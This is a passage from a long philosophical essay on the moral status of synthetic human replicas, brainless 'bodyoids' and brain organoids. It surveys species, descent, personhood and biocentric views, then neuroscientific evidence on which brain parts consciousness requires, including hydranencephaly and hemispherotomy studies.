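Kleiner's commentary contains a more surprising exception. To escape his own dilemma, he suggests defining biological naturalism as the view that no single kind of mathematical description captures what makes organisms able to feel pain. He then reasons that artificial and synthetic systems can't be conscious in virtue of what they are, insofar as making something artificial requires a formal description of it. This argument doesn't clearly exclude case B. The makers in that case work from a written genome, but a genome describes only a small part of a body, and the cells produce the rest as the replica grows.

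The argument applies better to an exact duplicate built from a complete scan, because its makers would have a full description of it. But that description would fit the person they scanned equally well. If that person can feel pain, then fitting the description doesn't stop a being from feeling pain.

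## Moral status from human descent, human kind or life itself

Functionalists and biological naturalists would both examine a replica's body to decide whether it could be hurt. Other people base moral status on having human parents or being a living human, even if the body shows no sign of experience. Their views matter most for bodies that probably feel nothing, such as a human body grown without a brain. But they also affect replicas that think and feel as much as anyone, since a view that requires human descent may exclude a replica without human ancestors.

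### Species as family trees

If full moral status comes from belonging to *Homo sapiens*, whether a replica has it depends on what makes an organism a member of a species. Many biologists and philosophers think membership depends on descent, which would exclude a replica not descended from humans.

An atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it came from, but species don't seem to be defined by a trait in this way. No trait belongs to every tiger and to nothing else, since a tiger born without stripes or with three legs is still a tiger. Species also change over time, so an animal may look unlike its distant ancestors. The members of a species share a place in one line of descent. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull therefore argued that a species is a historical individual, with a beginning and an end, and that organisms are parts of it as people are parts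 of a family. Hull accepted that if animals identical to an extinct pterodactyl evolved again from different ancestors, they would be a new species.

By the same reasoning, an exact duplicate of a human adult is not *Homo sapiens*, because it has no parents, even though it has all of the original's genes. The biochemical replica in case B has no ancestors, so it isn't *Homo sapiens* either. The bodies and brain organoids in case C continue the human line because they grow from human cells.

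There is some room to argue that the replica belongs to the human species. A machine that builds a duplicate from a scan takes its plan from a living person, and someone could call that an unusual kind of descent. Botanists also don't require a species to have a single origin. Two kinds of goatsbeard in the north-western United States formed many times in separate places, when introduced European species crossed, and botanists give all the plants of each kind one name. But those plants had living parents, and case B did not. The replica has a stronger claim under another common definition, which treats a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another. It could have a daughter with an ordinary human, and she would have human ancestors on one side only.

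Human descent alone isn't enough for moral status. Laboratories still grow cells descended from a tumour that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. These cells have human ancestors, but nobody thinks they have rights. Requiring membership of a particular species also causes problems. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* points out that species evolve from one another, so some animals will belong to no particular species, and that chimeras mix genetic material from more than one. If there is no answer to which species an animal belongs to, its moral status can't depend on its species.

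### Being one of us

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people were entitled to favour their fellow humans. A racist has no good answer when asked why a man's race should matter to how we treat him, but Williams thought that "it's a human being" does give a reason for helping someone. Julian Savulescu replied that it may seem so to us only because we are human ourselves, just as "he's white" may seem a good reason to a white supremacist.

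Even if Williams is right, his reason may not exclude replicas. People who say "it's a human being" as they run towards a burning car are not thinking about biological classification. They would probably say the same about a replica, and few would take it back after learning how the replica was made.

T. M. Scanlon gives descent a more limited role. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he bases a central part of morality on what people can justify to one another. This seems to leave out infants and people with very severe cognitive disabilities. He answers that being "of human born" is itself a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. These people are born to us, or to others to whom we owe justification, and he doesn't think responding to that tie is prejudice.

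Scanlon uses the tie of birth to include people, so lacking it doesn't count against an adult replica that can give and weigh reasons. A replica that can't, such as a case B child with a severe cognitive disability, is more difficult. Scanlon's reason covers a child who has the same disability and human parents, but apparently not the replica. It might cover her if her makers count as parents, or if a woman carried her to term, since she would then literally have been born of a human. But it is hard to believe that her standing depends on whether the laboratory used a woman's womb or an artificial one.

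Another way to include the disabled replica is to look at what is normal for her kind. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, quotes the philosopher Matthew Liao on people who have rights by "belonging to the kind of beings that typically have the relevant attributes". If kinds are lineages, the replica belongs to no such kind. We could compare her with humans because she is built like them, but then her moral status would rest on likeness rather than descent.

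James Rachels rejected all of these approaches. Under his moral individualism, set out in 1990, how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. He imagined a chimpanzee that learns to read and speak English and wants to attend university. We could not justify excluding it by saying that universities are for humans because only humans can read. Jeff McMahan makes the same point about moral status with his "superchimp", a chimpanzee given the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps by gene editing. The superchimp seems to deserve the moral status of a ten-year-old, but anyone who thinks this status requires membership of a cognitively sophisticated species has to deny that.

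The biochemical replica is much like the superchimp, since it has a mind like ours but not our ancestry. Moral individualists would give it and the exact duplicate full status. They would give none to a body that never has a mind, and a brain organoid's status would depend on what it can feel, if anything. The difficulty for individualists is that, if only individual capacities count, some people with severe cognitive impairments have no higher status than some animals. Peter Singer responds that we should treat the animals much better. Most people would still rank the humans higher, and that conviction is the main reason accounts based on birth and kind survive. But it concerns people with few mental capacities, so it gives no reason to assign a lower status to a replica that has all of them.

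### What English law protects

Ancestry could affect a replica's legal status even if it doesn't matter morally. In *Legally Human?*, Lawrence and Brazier (2018) consider how English law would treat radically enhanced descendants of today's humans, conscious machines, and organisms built through synthetic biology. Neither the common law nor the European Convention on Human Rights defines "human". The Convention protects the life of "everyone", which according to a Council of Europe guide means only humans.

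Enhanced descendants would probably still count as human. Lawrence and Brazier imagine two distant relations, Zara and Ava, with similar abilities. Zara got hers through education and ordinary inheritance, and Ava through deliberate biotechnology. They think it would be nonsense to call one human and not the other. But they doubt that the simple reading of the Convention would cover someone built from a synthetic human genome, which is roughly case B.

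The old law of murder may be broader, covering a replica that can reason even if it has no ancestors. In the seventeenth century Sir Edward Coke defined murder as the unlawful killing of "any reasonable creature" under the King's peace. Later lawyers took "reasonable" to mean human, but the legal scholar Waller says in an article that Coke used the word in its older sense of "able to reason".

If neither route worked, the law might treat the replica as it treats an animal, which people can own and sometimes destroy. British law wouldn't let a clinic implant a synthetic embryo in a woman, but a child developed from one could be born abroad and come to Britain. Lawrence and Brazier see a strong case for giving such beings the same basic rights to life, liberty and freedom from inhumane treatment as other people. Their argument rests mostly on what the beings can think and understand, so it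 gives much less support for granting those rights to a mindless body.

### A genetic basis for moral agency

Liao wanted an account that gives rights to infants and people in comas without favouring a species. In a 2010 article he proposed that an organism has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the physical code from which the ability to act on moral reasons can develop. A newborn already has this code, though she can't yet act on moral reasons. Liao presents the genetic basis as one sufficient ground for rights, so a being without it could still have rights on other grounds.

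Liao's account resembles the view that moral status comes from the potential to develop a mind, but it is meant to avoid that view's best-known problem. An egg and a sperm in separate dishes also have the potential to become a person, and hardly anyone thinks the pair has rights. Liao instead bases rights on something an organism already has. The restriction to organisms matters because nearly every cell in a human body contains the same code, and scratching off a skin cell does not wrong it.

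On Liao's account, exact duplicates and biochemical replicas both qualify. A duplicate has the original's genome, and what a genome can do doesn't depend on whether it came from a parent or a synthesiser. The disabled replica in the hospital bed would therefore qualify too, unless her disability came from the absence of the relevant genes. A brain organoid has the genes but doesn't qualify, because it isn't an organism. Whether a living body without a brain qualifies depends on how its makers prevented the brain from forming. Deleting many of the genes that build a brain would remove the genetic basis, but blocking one early step and leaving the rest intact might not.

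This result is uncomfortable because the two bodies would be equally unable to feel or think. The problem seems to be that Liao gives weight to code that never does anything. Suppose a geneticist gave a mouse every gene needed for a moral agent's brain, then permanently silenced them. The mouse would live just like other mice. Few people would say it had gained a child's right to life, but on Liao's account it is hard to say why not, unless silenced genes don't count. If they don't, some human beings whom Liao wants to include may lose their protection too.

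### Every living human body as a person

On an older view, none of these genetic details matter. The medieval philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. Matthew Nelson, who teaches Catholic anthropology, applies this definition in Catholic World Report's *The use of human “bodyoids”*. The argument goes as follows:

1. Every living thing has a soul, which is what makes it alive.
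2. The soul of a living human body is a rational soul, with an innate capacity for knowledge and love.
3. Whatever has a rational nature is a person, even if disease or engineering stops the capacity from ever showing itself.
4. So every living human body is a person.

Someone who has never been conscious is then as much a person as Albert Einstein. Nelson explicitly accepts this, including for a body genetically incapable of experience.

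Nelson adds an argument that doesn't mention souls. The philosopher Peter Hacker thinks it is a mistake to say that a brain thinks or feels, because only the whole human being does. Nelson infers that personhood can't come from the brain. An example from McKeown, who also warns against this mistake, shows why the inference fails. It is the plane that flies, not its engines, but it doesn't follow that the plane could fly without them. Likewise, even if only whole human beings feel pain, they may need a brain to do it. So Nelson's conclusion depends on the claim about souls, or at least on the claim that a living thing keeps its rational nature when it has no organ for reasoning.

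For an exact duplicate or a biochemical replica, the question is whether a body without human parents is a human body. Nelson writes that Catholics value every living body "whatever his origin", which suggests that such a body is human. His attitude to in vitro fertilisation suggests the same. The Catholic Church condemns it, partly because it replaces the union of husband and wife with a laboratory process, but a 1987 Church document states that the resulting embryos are human beings with rights. A Catholic could similarly think it very wrong to build a replica and just as wrong to treat the replica as less than a person.

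Embryo models made from stem cells are a harder case because, under the usual formula, a human being has rights from conception, and these models were never conceived. In a recent exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, de Graeff and de Proost (2025), in *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models*, discuss an argument by Gyngell and colleagues that no intrinsic difference between the models and embryos from fertilisation would justify giving the embryos higher status. Someone could use this argument to protect the models if they think embryos have full status, or to permit more research on both if they think embryos have very little.

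The human-nature view also distinguishes between the two versions of case C. It counts a living body without a brain as a person, but a brain organoid as only a piece of tissue. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* instead bases moral status on capacities such as consciousness and the ability to form preferences, and it allows partial status for beings that have these to some extent. On that view, an organoid that could feel a little would matter more than a whole body that felt nothing.

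### The good of things that feel nothing

Some environmental philosophers think that being alive is enough for moral status, whether or not the organism is human. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every organism has a good of its own. Drought is bad for an oak even if nobody wants the oak, whereas rust is bad for a car only because somebody wants to drive it. McKeown uses Stephen Puryear's distinction to argue against giving this kind of good much moral weight. Harvesting may matter *for* a wheat plant, since it stops the plant from doing what wheat does, but it can't matter *to* the plant.

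People who think an oak has moral status have to explain what makes drought bad for it. Many appeal to what the tree's parts were selected to do, just as some philosophers appeal to selected functions to explain what thoughts are about. On this view, roots are for taking up water, so whatever stops them from doing it is bad for the tree.

This account faces a dilemma over synthetic organisms, as John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013. Suppose a laboratory uses chemicals to build a bacterium identical to a wild one. If only natural selection can give parts a function, then only the wild bacterium has a good of its own. An antibiotic that bursts both in the same way would be bad for only the wild one. If a designer's choices can also give parts a function, the built bacterium has a good of its own, but so does a can opener, because an engineer chose its blade to cut.

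Basl and Sandler accepted that ordinary artefacts have a good of their own. This doesn't imply that anyone owes artefacts anything, but it makes it harder to argue that living things deserve respect simply because they have a good. Anyone who argues this must either accept that artefacts deserve respect too or find some further difference between artefacts and living things.

The dilemma is most serious for organisms with new designs. It is less serious for copies, because copying a human body or genome plausibly passes on its selected functions, so a copied replica's kidneys would have the function of filtering blood. In case C, a living body grown from human cells inherits its organs' functions in the ordinary way, whether or not it has a brain. It would therefore have a good of its own, and damage to its liver would be bad for it in the way that drought is bad for an oak. If oaks have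 some moral status, this body would too, but much less than a person has.

### Three arguments against making artificial life

Douglas and colleagues reject three arguments that creating artificial life is morally worse than deriving similar life from existing organisms. One is that perhaps nobody should build an organism if nobody can say what is good for it.

The argument from uncertain moral status also begins with selected functions. An artificial organism has no ancestors to inherit such functions from, so it is unclear what functioning well would be for it. If organisms have an interest in functioning well, its interests are also unclear. If interests give rise to moral protections, it is then unclear what people owe it, and they may underestimate this and treat it wrongly. That risk is a reason not to make it.

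A maker's purpose does not seem to settle how an organism ought to function. Douglas and colleagues imagine a scientist who builds a chimpanzee solely for medical experiments. It is docile and gets human diseases in the way the experiments require, but it would be odd to conclude that it is doing well. The same things seem to be good for it as for other chimpanzees, although its history gives no reason to say so.

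Douglas and colleagues think the better response is to stop deriving moral protection from functions. If functions were enough, bacteria would have moral protection, and limiting the argument to conscious animals still leaves strange results. The human brain may have evolved partly to produce hostility to strangers, but that gives nobody a moral reason to help people stay xenophobic. On the functional view, a brain-dead man would also have an interest in life support, even if he had refused it in advance, because the machine keeps some of his organs functioning. And a person would lose protection if it turned out that she had formed by chance or scientists had built the embryo she grew from. Douglas and colleagues very much doubt that anyone would change their view of her interests after such a discovery.

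They also point out that the same problem arises for the many genetically engineered animals that descend from ordinary ones. Because engineers have altered these animals, natural selection doesn't fully determine how they ought to function either.

These objections are persuasive against the premises about function, but the worry at the end of the argument doesn't depend on those premises. People could also underestimate what they owe a replica because they are unsure whether it feels anything, or because the law doesn't say whether they can own it, and the damage would be just as bad. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people may already underestimate what they owe farm animals because they think of the animals as existing for human purposes.

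Another argument is that scientists who make life are playing God. Douglas and colleagues set aside the religious version and consider two secular ones, that making life is arrogant and that it is dangerous. They reply that a scientist who makes an artificial microbe to produce medicine need not be more arrogant than one who modifies a natural microbe. Danger depends on what an organism does, so an artificial version of a harmless fermenting microbe is safer than natural anthrax. They also suspect that very foreign organisms would do less harm than familiar ones, because predators and parasites usually need a long shared history with their victims. But in 2024 a group that included Kate Adamala, one of the scientists behind SpudCell, warned that bacteria made from mirror-image molecules might escape immune defences. That warning supports the claim that danger depends on an organism's properties,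 but not the suspicion that very foreign organisms would do less harm.

The remaining argument comes from Mildred Cho and colleagues, who worried in 1999 that creating life would persuade people that life is only chemicals and lead them to respect living things less. Douglas and colleagues answer that an artificial organism would refute only vitalism, the idea that life needs a non-physical ingredient, which biologists gave up long ago. They add that people generally respect one another for their minds, so learning how to assemble a cell shouldn't change much. They offer no survey evidence for this prediction about public attitudes, but they rightly note that the other side has none either.

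### Bodies grown without brains

In March 2025, three Stanford academics suggested using stem cells to create "bodyoids", living bodies with no possibility of consciousness or perception (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025, *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*). Bodyoids would be a test case for all of these views. Researchers would combine embryo models with genetic techniques that stop the brain from developing, and might grow the result in an artificial womb. Human bodyoids could supply organs for transplant and allow more reliable drug testing than mice. Animal bodyoids could supply meat without the death of a sentient animal. The three academics call the ethical concerns about human bodyoids substantial and stop short of recommending that anyone make one.

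A year later a Californian company, R3 Bio, announced similar plans. *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* (Mullin, 2026), published in Wired, reported that the company was pitching structures with all the typical organs except a brain as a replacement for laboratory animals. Its co-founder Alice Gilman said the long-term goal was to make human versions as a source of tissues and organs. On 30 March 2026 Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" to serve as backup bodies for people who want to live longer.

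R3 Bio called the coverage sensational in a response on its website. It said that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, doesn't produce the large structures that the media had envisioned, and doesn't work with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) observes that R3 Bio never says in the statement whether the coverage was accurate. The company's description of its work is compatible with the coverage, since a company can work on cells today and pitch bodies for the future. No one has reported that a human bodyoid exists.

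The moral argument in favour of bodyoids runs roughly as follows:

1. A human body without the brain parts needed for experience can't feel or be aware of anything.
2. A being that can never feel or be aware of anything has no interests that count for its own sake.
3. If it has no such interests, taking its organs or testing drugs on it doesn't wrong it.

Greely told Wired that if a living entity had no brain at all, people would be "pretty comfortable with thinking it can't feel pain". It is harder to say how much of the brain would have to be missing, but the best-known critics don't rely on that question and instead reject premise 2.

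Nelson rejects it because he thinks a living human body is a person whether or not it has a brain, so he concludes that a bodyoid would be a person created entirely for others' use. He allows that people may use one another in some ways. For example, a father can ask his son to help on the farm because the work is also good for the boy. But nothing that happens to a bodyoid would be for its own good. Premise 3 would then have nothing to apply to, and no number of transplants could justify the practice.

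*Zombie Bioethics* (First Things), which opens with the same text as *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (The Free Press, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion but relies more on medical evidence. It describes a bodyoid as "a profoundly disabled human being" and argues against the idea that a human body without brain function is dead. A brain-dead patient on a ventilator makes urine and bile, fights infections and heals wounds. Brain-dead children grow, and brain-dead women have carried pregnancies for months. The article concludes that the brain adjusts the work of the other organs but isn't what unites them.

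This is good evidence that a bodyoid could be a living organism and not just a collection of organs. But defenders of bodyoids already call them living bodies. They deny that being alive and human gives a body interests of its own, and the bile and the healing wounds don't bear on that. Someone who agrees with Taylor about oaks might disagree with these defenders, but would consider the bodyoid's claim about as strong as an oak's.

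Gilman seems to answer the charge of disability in a reply quoted by The Jerusalem Post. "It's not missing anything," she said of the organ sacks, because the company designs them to have only what it wants. This makes the designer's purpose the standard for what counts as missing, which is what sounded wrong in the case of the chimpanzee built for experiments. Compared with other human bodies, a bodyoid is missing a great deal. But the chimpanzee can suffer from being treated according to its maker's plans, and the bodyoid can't if premise 1 is true. Gilman would do better to accept that something is missing and ask whether anyone is worse off as a result.

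Charlesworth and colleagues compare a bodyoid to a very detailed mannequin, which looks human without being human. First Things answers that nobody runs drug trials on mannequins, and that scientists want bodyoids precisely because they would be human. The mannequin is a poor comparison, because it isn't alive. But drug trials need only human livers and human blood. A slice of human liver in a dish is useful for the same reason, and few people think the slice has rights. So a bodyoid's usefulness in drug trials doesn't show that it is human in the morally relevant sense.

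Both sides worry about people who already exist. Charlesworth and colleagues write that perhaps the deepest issue is that bodyoids might lower the standing of real people who lack consciousness, such as coma patients and babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain. Someone who accepts premise 2 can easily distinguish a coma patient from a bodyoid, because the patient had plans and relationships and may wake up. The baby is harder to distinguish, since she may never feel anything either. Scanlon's tie of birth gives a reason to treat her differently, because she is somebody's daughter. That reason would weaken if a woman carried the bodyoid. First Things notes that this is possible in principle, since an altered embryo could be placed in a womb as in ordinary fertility treatment.

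It could also matter when researchers block brain development. If they did it in an embryo that was already growing normally, they would take away the conscious life it was going to have, and anyone who bases moral status on potential should object. If they edited the stem cell before there was an embryo, no embryo would ever have had that future. Nelson thinks the timing makes no difference, because the result is a living human body either way.

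## Which parts of a human body experience requires

The argument for bodyoids assumes that a human body can't feel anything without certain parts of the brain, and neuroscientists disagree about which parts those are. Researchers can't find out by removing parts of people one at a time, as geneticists deleted genes from the X chromosome. But disease and surgery have removed or disconnected many parts of the nervous system, and laboratories can now keep isolated pieces of brain tissue alive.

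The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but people born without one are still conscious. They do have trouble with movement and speech. Most of the dispute concerns the cerebral cortex and the brainstem. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain's two hemispheres. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and heartbeat, and keeps the rest of the brain awake. The thalamus lies between the two and passes most sensory signals on to the cortex.

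### Children with almost no cortex

Children with hydranencephaly are the main reason to doubt the usual view that human experience depends on the cortex. In many of them, a stroke before birth destroyed most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid filled the space inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem survives. A newborn with the condition can seem healthy, and doctors sometimes notice nothing for months. Many of these children die in infancy, but with good care some live for decades.

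Doctors have routinely classed children born with little or no cerebral cortex as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues disputed this in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), after assessing four such children in good conditions. They judged all four conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) recounts that the children responded to pain, preferred some music to other music, and could tell familiar people from strangers.

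The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker joined an internet group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and in October 2004 spent a week with five of the families (Merker 2007). The children were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed, and when they disliked something they fussed, cried or arched their backs. A familiar adult could lead them from smiling to giggling to great excitement. A few had learned to work a switch that turned on a favourite toy.

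The children also had absence seizures, in which a person briefly stops responding, and their parents could easily tell when a child was "back". Merker considers this strong evidence that the children were conscious, since a child who was never conscious would have no consciousness to lose. But parents see only that the child stops responding and then starts again, which could happen whether or not the child ever feels anything.

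Experiments on animals fit Merker's view. After rats recover from having their cortex removed, they groom, play, swim, mate and raise pups, with some deficits, and a casual observer wouldn't distinguish them from normal rats. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze. When researchers stimulate the midbrain (the top of the brainstem) or the region around the thalamus, animals tend to perform whole, natural-looking acts, such as defending themselves. Stimulation higher up or lower down more often produces fragments of such acts.

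Merker starts from the problem of deciding what to do next, which requires an animal to combine information about its surroundings, its needs, and the movements it could make. He thinks the upper brainstem combines this information, and that consciousness in its most basic form consists in its being combined. The cortex adds detail and memory. His best example is breathing. People don't notice the level of gases in their blood while it is normal. When it becomes abnormal, they may have to clear an airway or climb out of a pit at once, and they feel a terrible sense of suffocation.

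### Whether the children's behaviour is enough

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, a 2021 defence of the usual view, objects that hydranencephaly rarely destroys the whole cortex. Merker didn't measure how much cortex the five children had left, and he recorded impressions rather than giving them standard tests. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, though sympathetic to Merker's side, notes that a published scan shows a remnant of the frontal lobe.

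Merker had anticipated this objection. The cortex that survives is often in the area for vision and hardly ever in the area for hearing, but the children generally hear well and see badly. If the surviving cortex were responsible for these abilities, we would expect the reverse. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled as humans do, although an autopsy found no nervous tissue above the thalamus.

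The comparison of hearing with vision is persuasive about hearing, but it doesn't rule out that a frontal remnant contributes to feeling. Gamper's patient had no remnant, but a smile is much weaker evidence of feeling than working a switch. The 2021 paper points out that many responses to stimulation also occur in adults under ether, who presumably feel nothing.

It also draws on evidence from brain injuries. Monkeys and rodents that lose the superior colliculus, the part of the midbrain at the centre of Merker's theory, can still see fairly well, while people who lose the primary visual cortex go blind. This is a serious problem for the claim that visual experience arises in the midbrain, but less of one for the claim that pain or distress does, since a blind person can still suffer.

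Other critics accept that the children are conscious in some sense but question which sense. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, distinguishes being awake from having experiences, and thinks the midbrain explains only the first. Another commentary, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), argues that nothing the children do seems to require reflective thought. That may be right, but neither a dog nor a replica would need reflective thought to be in pain.

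The evidence from the children comes from very few cases, and no one has combined careful scans with standard tests in a large group. It is still strong enough to affect how doctors should treat them. Merker reports that parents often meet with surprise when they ask for pain relief for a child who cries during a medical procedure. If the children do feel pain, withholding relief is cruel, and giving it to a child who feels nothing does very little harm.

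### Feeling and the brainstem

Merker's theory covers perception as well as emotion, while the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp concentrated on emotion. He found that electrical stimulation of certain sites below the cortex makes animals act as if they were enraged, frightened or eager. The animals will also work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which suggests that they like some and dislike others. He and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argued in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012) that it is a mistake to locate consciousness in the cortex.

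The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient who had lost both insulas to an infection. Some researchers thought the insula, a part of the cortex, was necessary for feeling oneself to exist. When someone asked the patient what he would say if his mind belonged to somebody else, he replied, "When was the transplant, I mean, the brain transplant?" He obviously had a sense of self. But he also had a great deal of other cortex, so the case counts only against theories that single out the insula.

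Solms (2019) argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* that we should look to feelings, rather than vision or memory, to explain what makes a state conscious. People can perceive and learn things without being aware of it, but he thinks a feeling has to be felt. He proposes that feelings come from the way the upper brainstem keeps the body within safe limits. Much of this regulation is automatic, but when the animal can't predict a situation, it has to find out what will work. Solms suggests that the animal feels bad as its uncertainty about meeting its needs grows, and good as that uncertainty shrinks.

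His main evidence comes from brain damage. If a structure produces consciousness, destroying it should end consciousness. Animals without a cortex stay awake and pursue goals, but a small injury to the core of the brainstem can put a person into a coma. The smallest injuries that do so lie in or near a group of cells called the parabrachial nuclei.

Christof Koch thinks experience arises in the cortex, and he calls the brainstem nuclei "enablers" of consciousness. On this view, experience depends on these nuclei but they don't produce it, just as a television needs a power cable but the cable doesn't produce the picture. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield gave the upper brainstem a central role in consciousness. According to *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, his critics likened it to the janitors who heat a university's classrooms.

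Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), explain why it matters whether something is only an enabler of consciousness. Lightning may start a forest fire, but a cigarette could have started it too. Similarly, if the brainstem merely causes the cortex to become conscious, an electrical device might do so instead. But if brainstem activity is part of the experience itself, no substitute acting on the cortex from outside would be enough. The fact that a brainstem injury can put someone into a coma is consistent with both possibilities.

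Brain scans of people at different levels of consciousness haven't settled it either. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* (2022) found that patterns of activity in the cortex and in the structures beneath it each predicted a person's level of consciousness. Both sides would expect this result, because the two regions constantly affect each other.

Solms's argument about feelings also has a gap. By definition, nobody has a feeling without feeling it, but something can behave emotionally without having a feeling. Someone who doubts that a child without a cortex is conscious will say that she behaves emotionally but feels nothing. Her varied emotional behaviour, her learning and her living human brainstem together make this hard to believe, but the doubt isn't absurd.

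### How much the rest of the body contributes

Solms and Seth both connect feeling with regulating the body, and Damasio did so before them. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) he argued that emotions begin as changes in the body, such as a racing heart or a tense gut, and that the feeling of an emotion is the brain's representation of those changes. With Gil Carvalho he later placed the most basic feelings in the brainstem, where signals about the state of the body first come together. The 2021 defence of the cortex notes that this claim about the brainstem relied heavily on Merker's reports, so the weaknesses in those reports weaken it too.

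If feeling is about the body, people whose brains lose contact with much of the body should feel less. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries. Many said their anger and fear had weakened, and the loss tended to be greater in men with higher injuries, who had lost sensation from more of the body. But they were comparing their emotions with memories from years earlier, and their lives had changed in many other ways. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and in some cases stronger fear than before.

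Even an injury at the top of the neck doesn't cut the brain off from the body completely. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord. The nerves of the face are intact, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. A defender of Damasio can therefore accept that these people have rich emotional lives. But the injuries do show that nobody needs sensation from their limbs, or control over them, to feel.

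In locked-in syndrome, an injury to the front of the brainstem instead severs nearly all the fibres that carry commands to the muscles, usually leaving the person able only to blink and move their eyes up and down. They are fully conscious and can spell out sentences by blinking. In a survey that Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published in 2011, 47 of 65 such people described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Damasio thought that locked-in patients feel less terror than one would expect because the brain can no longer trigger the usual bodily reactions. The survey included only people who were able and willing to answer, so it doesn't show how common happiness or unhappiness is among locked-in people, but both are clearly possible.

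In extreme cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, a patient may lose all movement and much sensation. Bayne and colleagues describe patients so unresponsive that they seemed brain-dead, although their brain scans looked normal. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed, often with intense dreams and hallucinations. The anaesthetic ketamine can also briefly block sensation from the world and the body while the patient has experiences that may be terrifying.

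A replica could therefore lack working limbs, and perhaps all its senses, and still suffer. But these patients had all spent years in a working body, and their brains still received warm blood with the usual hormones. Their cases can't show whether a brain that had never been connected to a body would have experiences.

### Cortex cut off from everything else

Bayne and colleagues ask whether the isolation could go further. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that neither the senses nor the body influences, and that can't affect any movement. Theories on which experience extends into the body and its surroundings rule this out. Most other theories allow it, but differ on which isolated tissue would qualify.

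The best cases to study so far are people who have had a hemispherotomy. In this operation, a last resort for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere still controls the body, and the patient can talk about what they feel. The isolated hemisphere cannot report any experience. In some patients, its only remaining source of information about the world is the nerve for smell.

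*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) compared recordings from ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. The children were awake for the recordings, which used 19 scalp electrodes. The later recording was made between about seven months and three years after the operation.

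The team measured how quickly the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. To a rough approximation,

P(f) = c × f^β

where P is the power at frequency f, c is a constant, and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. If β is −3, it cuts the power to an eighth. A steeper fall means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. In earlier studies this number had also separated conscious from unconscious people in states where behaviour gives no clue, such as dreaming under ketamine.

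After surgery the fall became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings of 44 healthy children awake and asleep, the connected side looked awake, while the isolated side was between the two deepest stages of dreamless sleep. But the isolated side's waves were smaller and longer than in ordinary sleep, and it lacked the short bursts of activity that the thalamus normally adds.

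Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite very large slow waves, and people woken from the deepest sleep report some kind of experience about 30 per cent of the time. Activity in the damaged cortex was also a little slow before the operation, so disease may account for some of the slowing.

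Brain scans, however, suggest that an isolated hemisphere can retain activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy volunteers. The isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse in only eight of the patients. In those eight, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people, but the usual opposition between this network's activity and that of the rest of the cortex was weaker.

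Bauer and colleagues treat the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues doubt that it is a good guide to consciousness at all, because it can persist in coma and deep sleep and break down in people having vivid experiences on psychedelic drugs. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier scans of two children, in which a computer program matched the isolated hemispheres to patients with minimal consciousness. The electrical recordings deserve more weight than the scans, since researchers have tested them much more thoroughly against people's reports of whether they were conscious.

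The perturbational complexity index could in principle provide a more direct test. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record how the activity spreads, and measure how much the recording can be compressed. Responses that are simple or stay in one place compress well and score near 0, while those that spread widely and differ from region to region score higher. In one study, vegetative patients scored below 0.31 and locked-in patients above 0.5. No one has yet reported a score for an isolated human hemisphere, and Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating tissue prone to epilepsy carries risks.

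### A restored brain, and tissue grown in a dish

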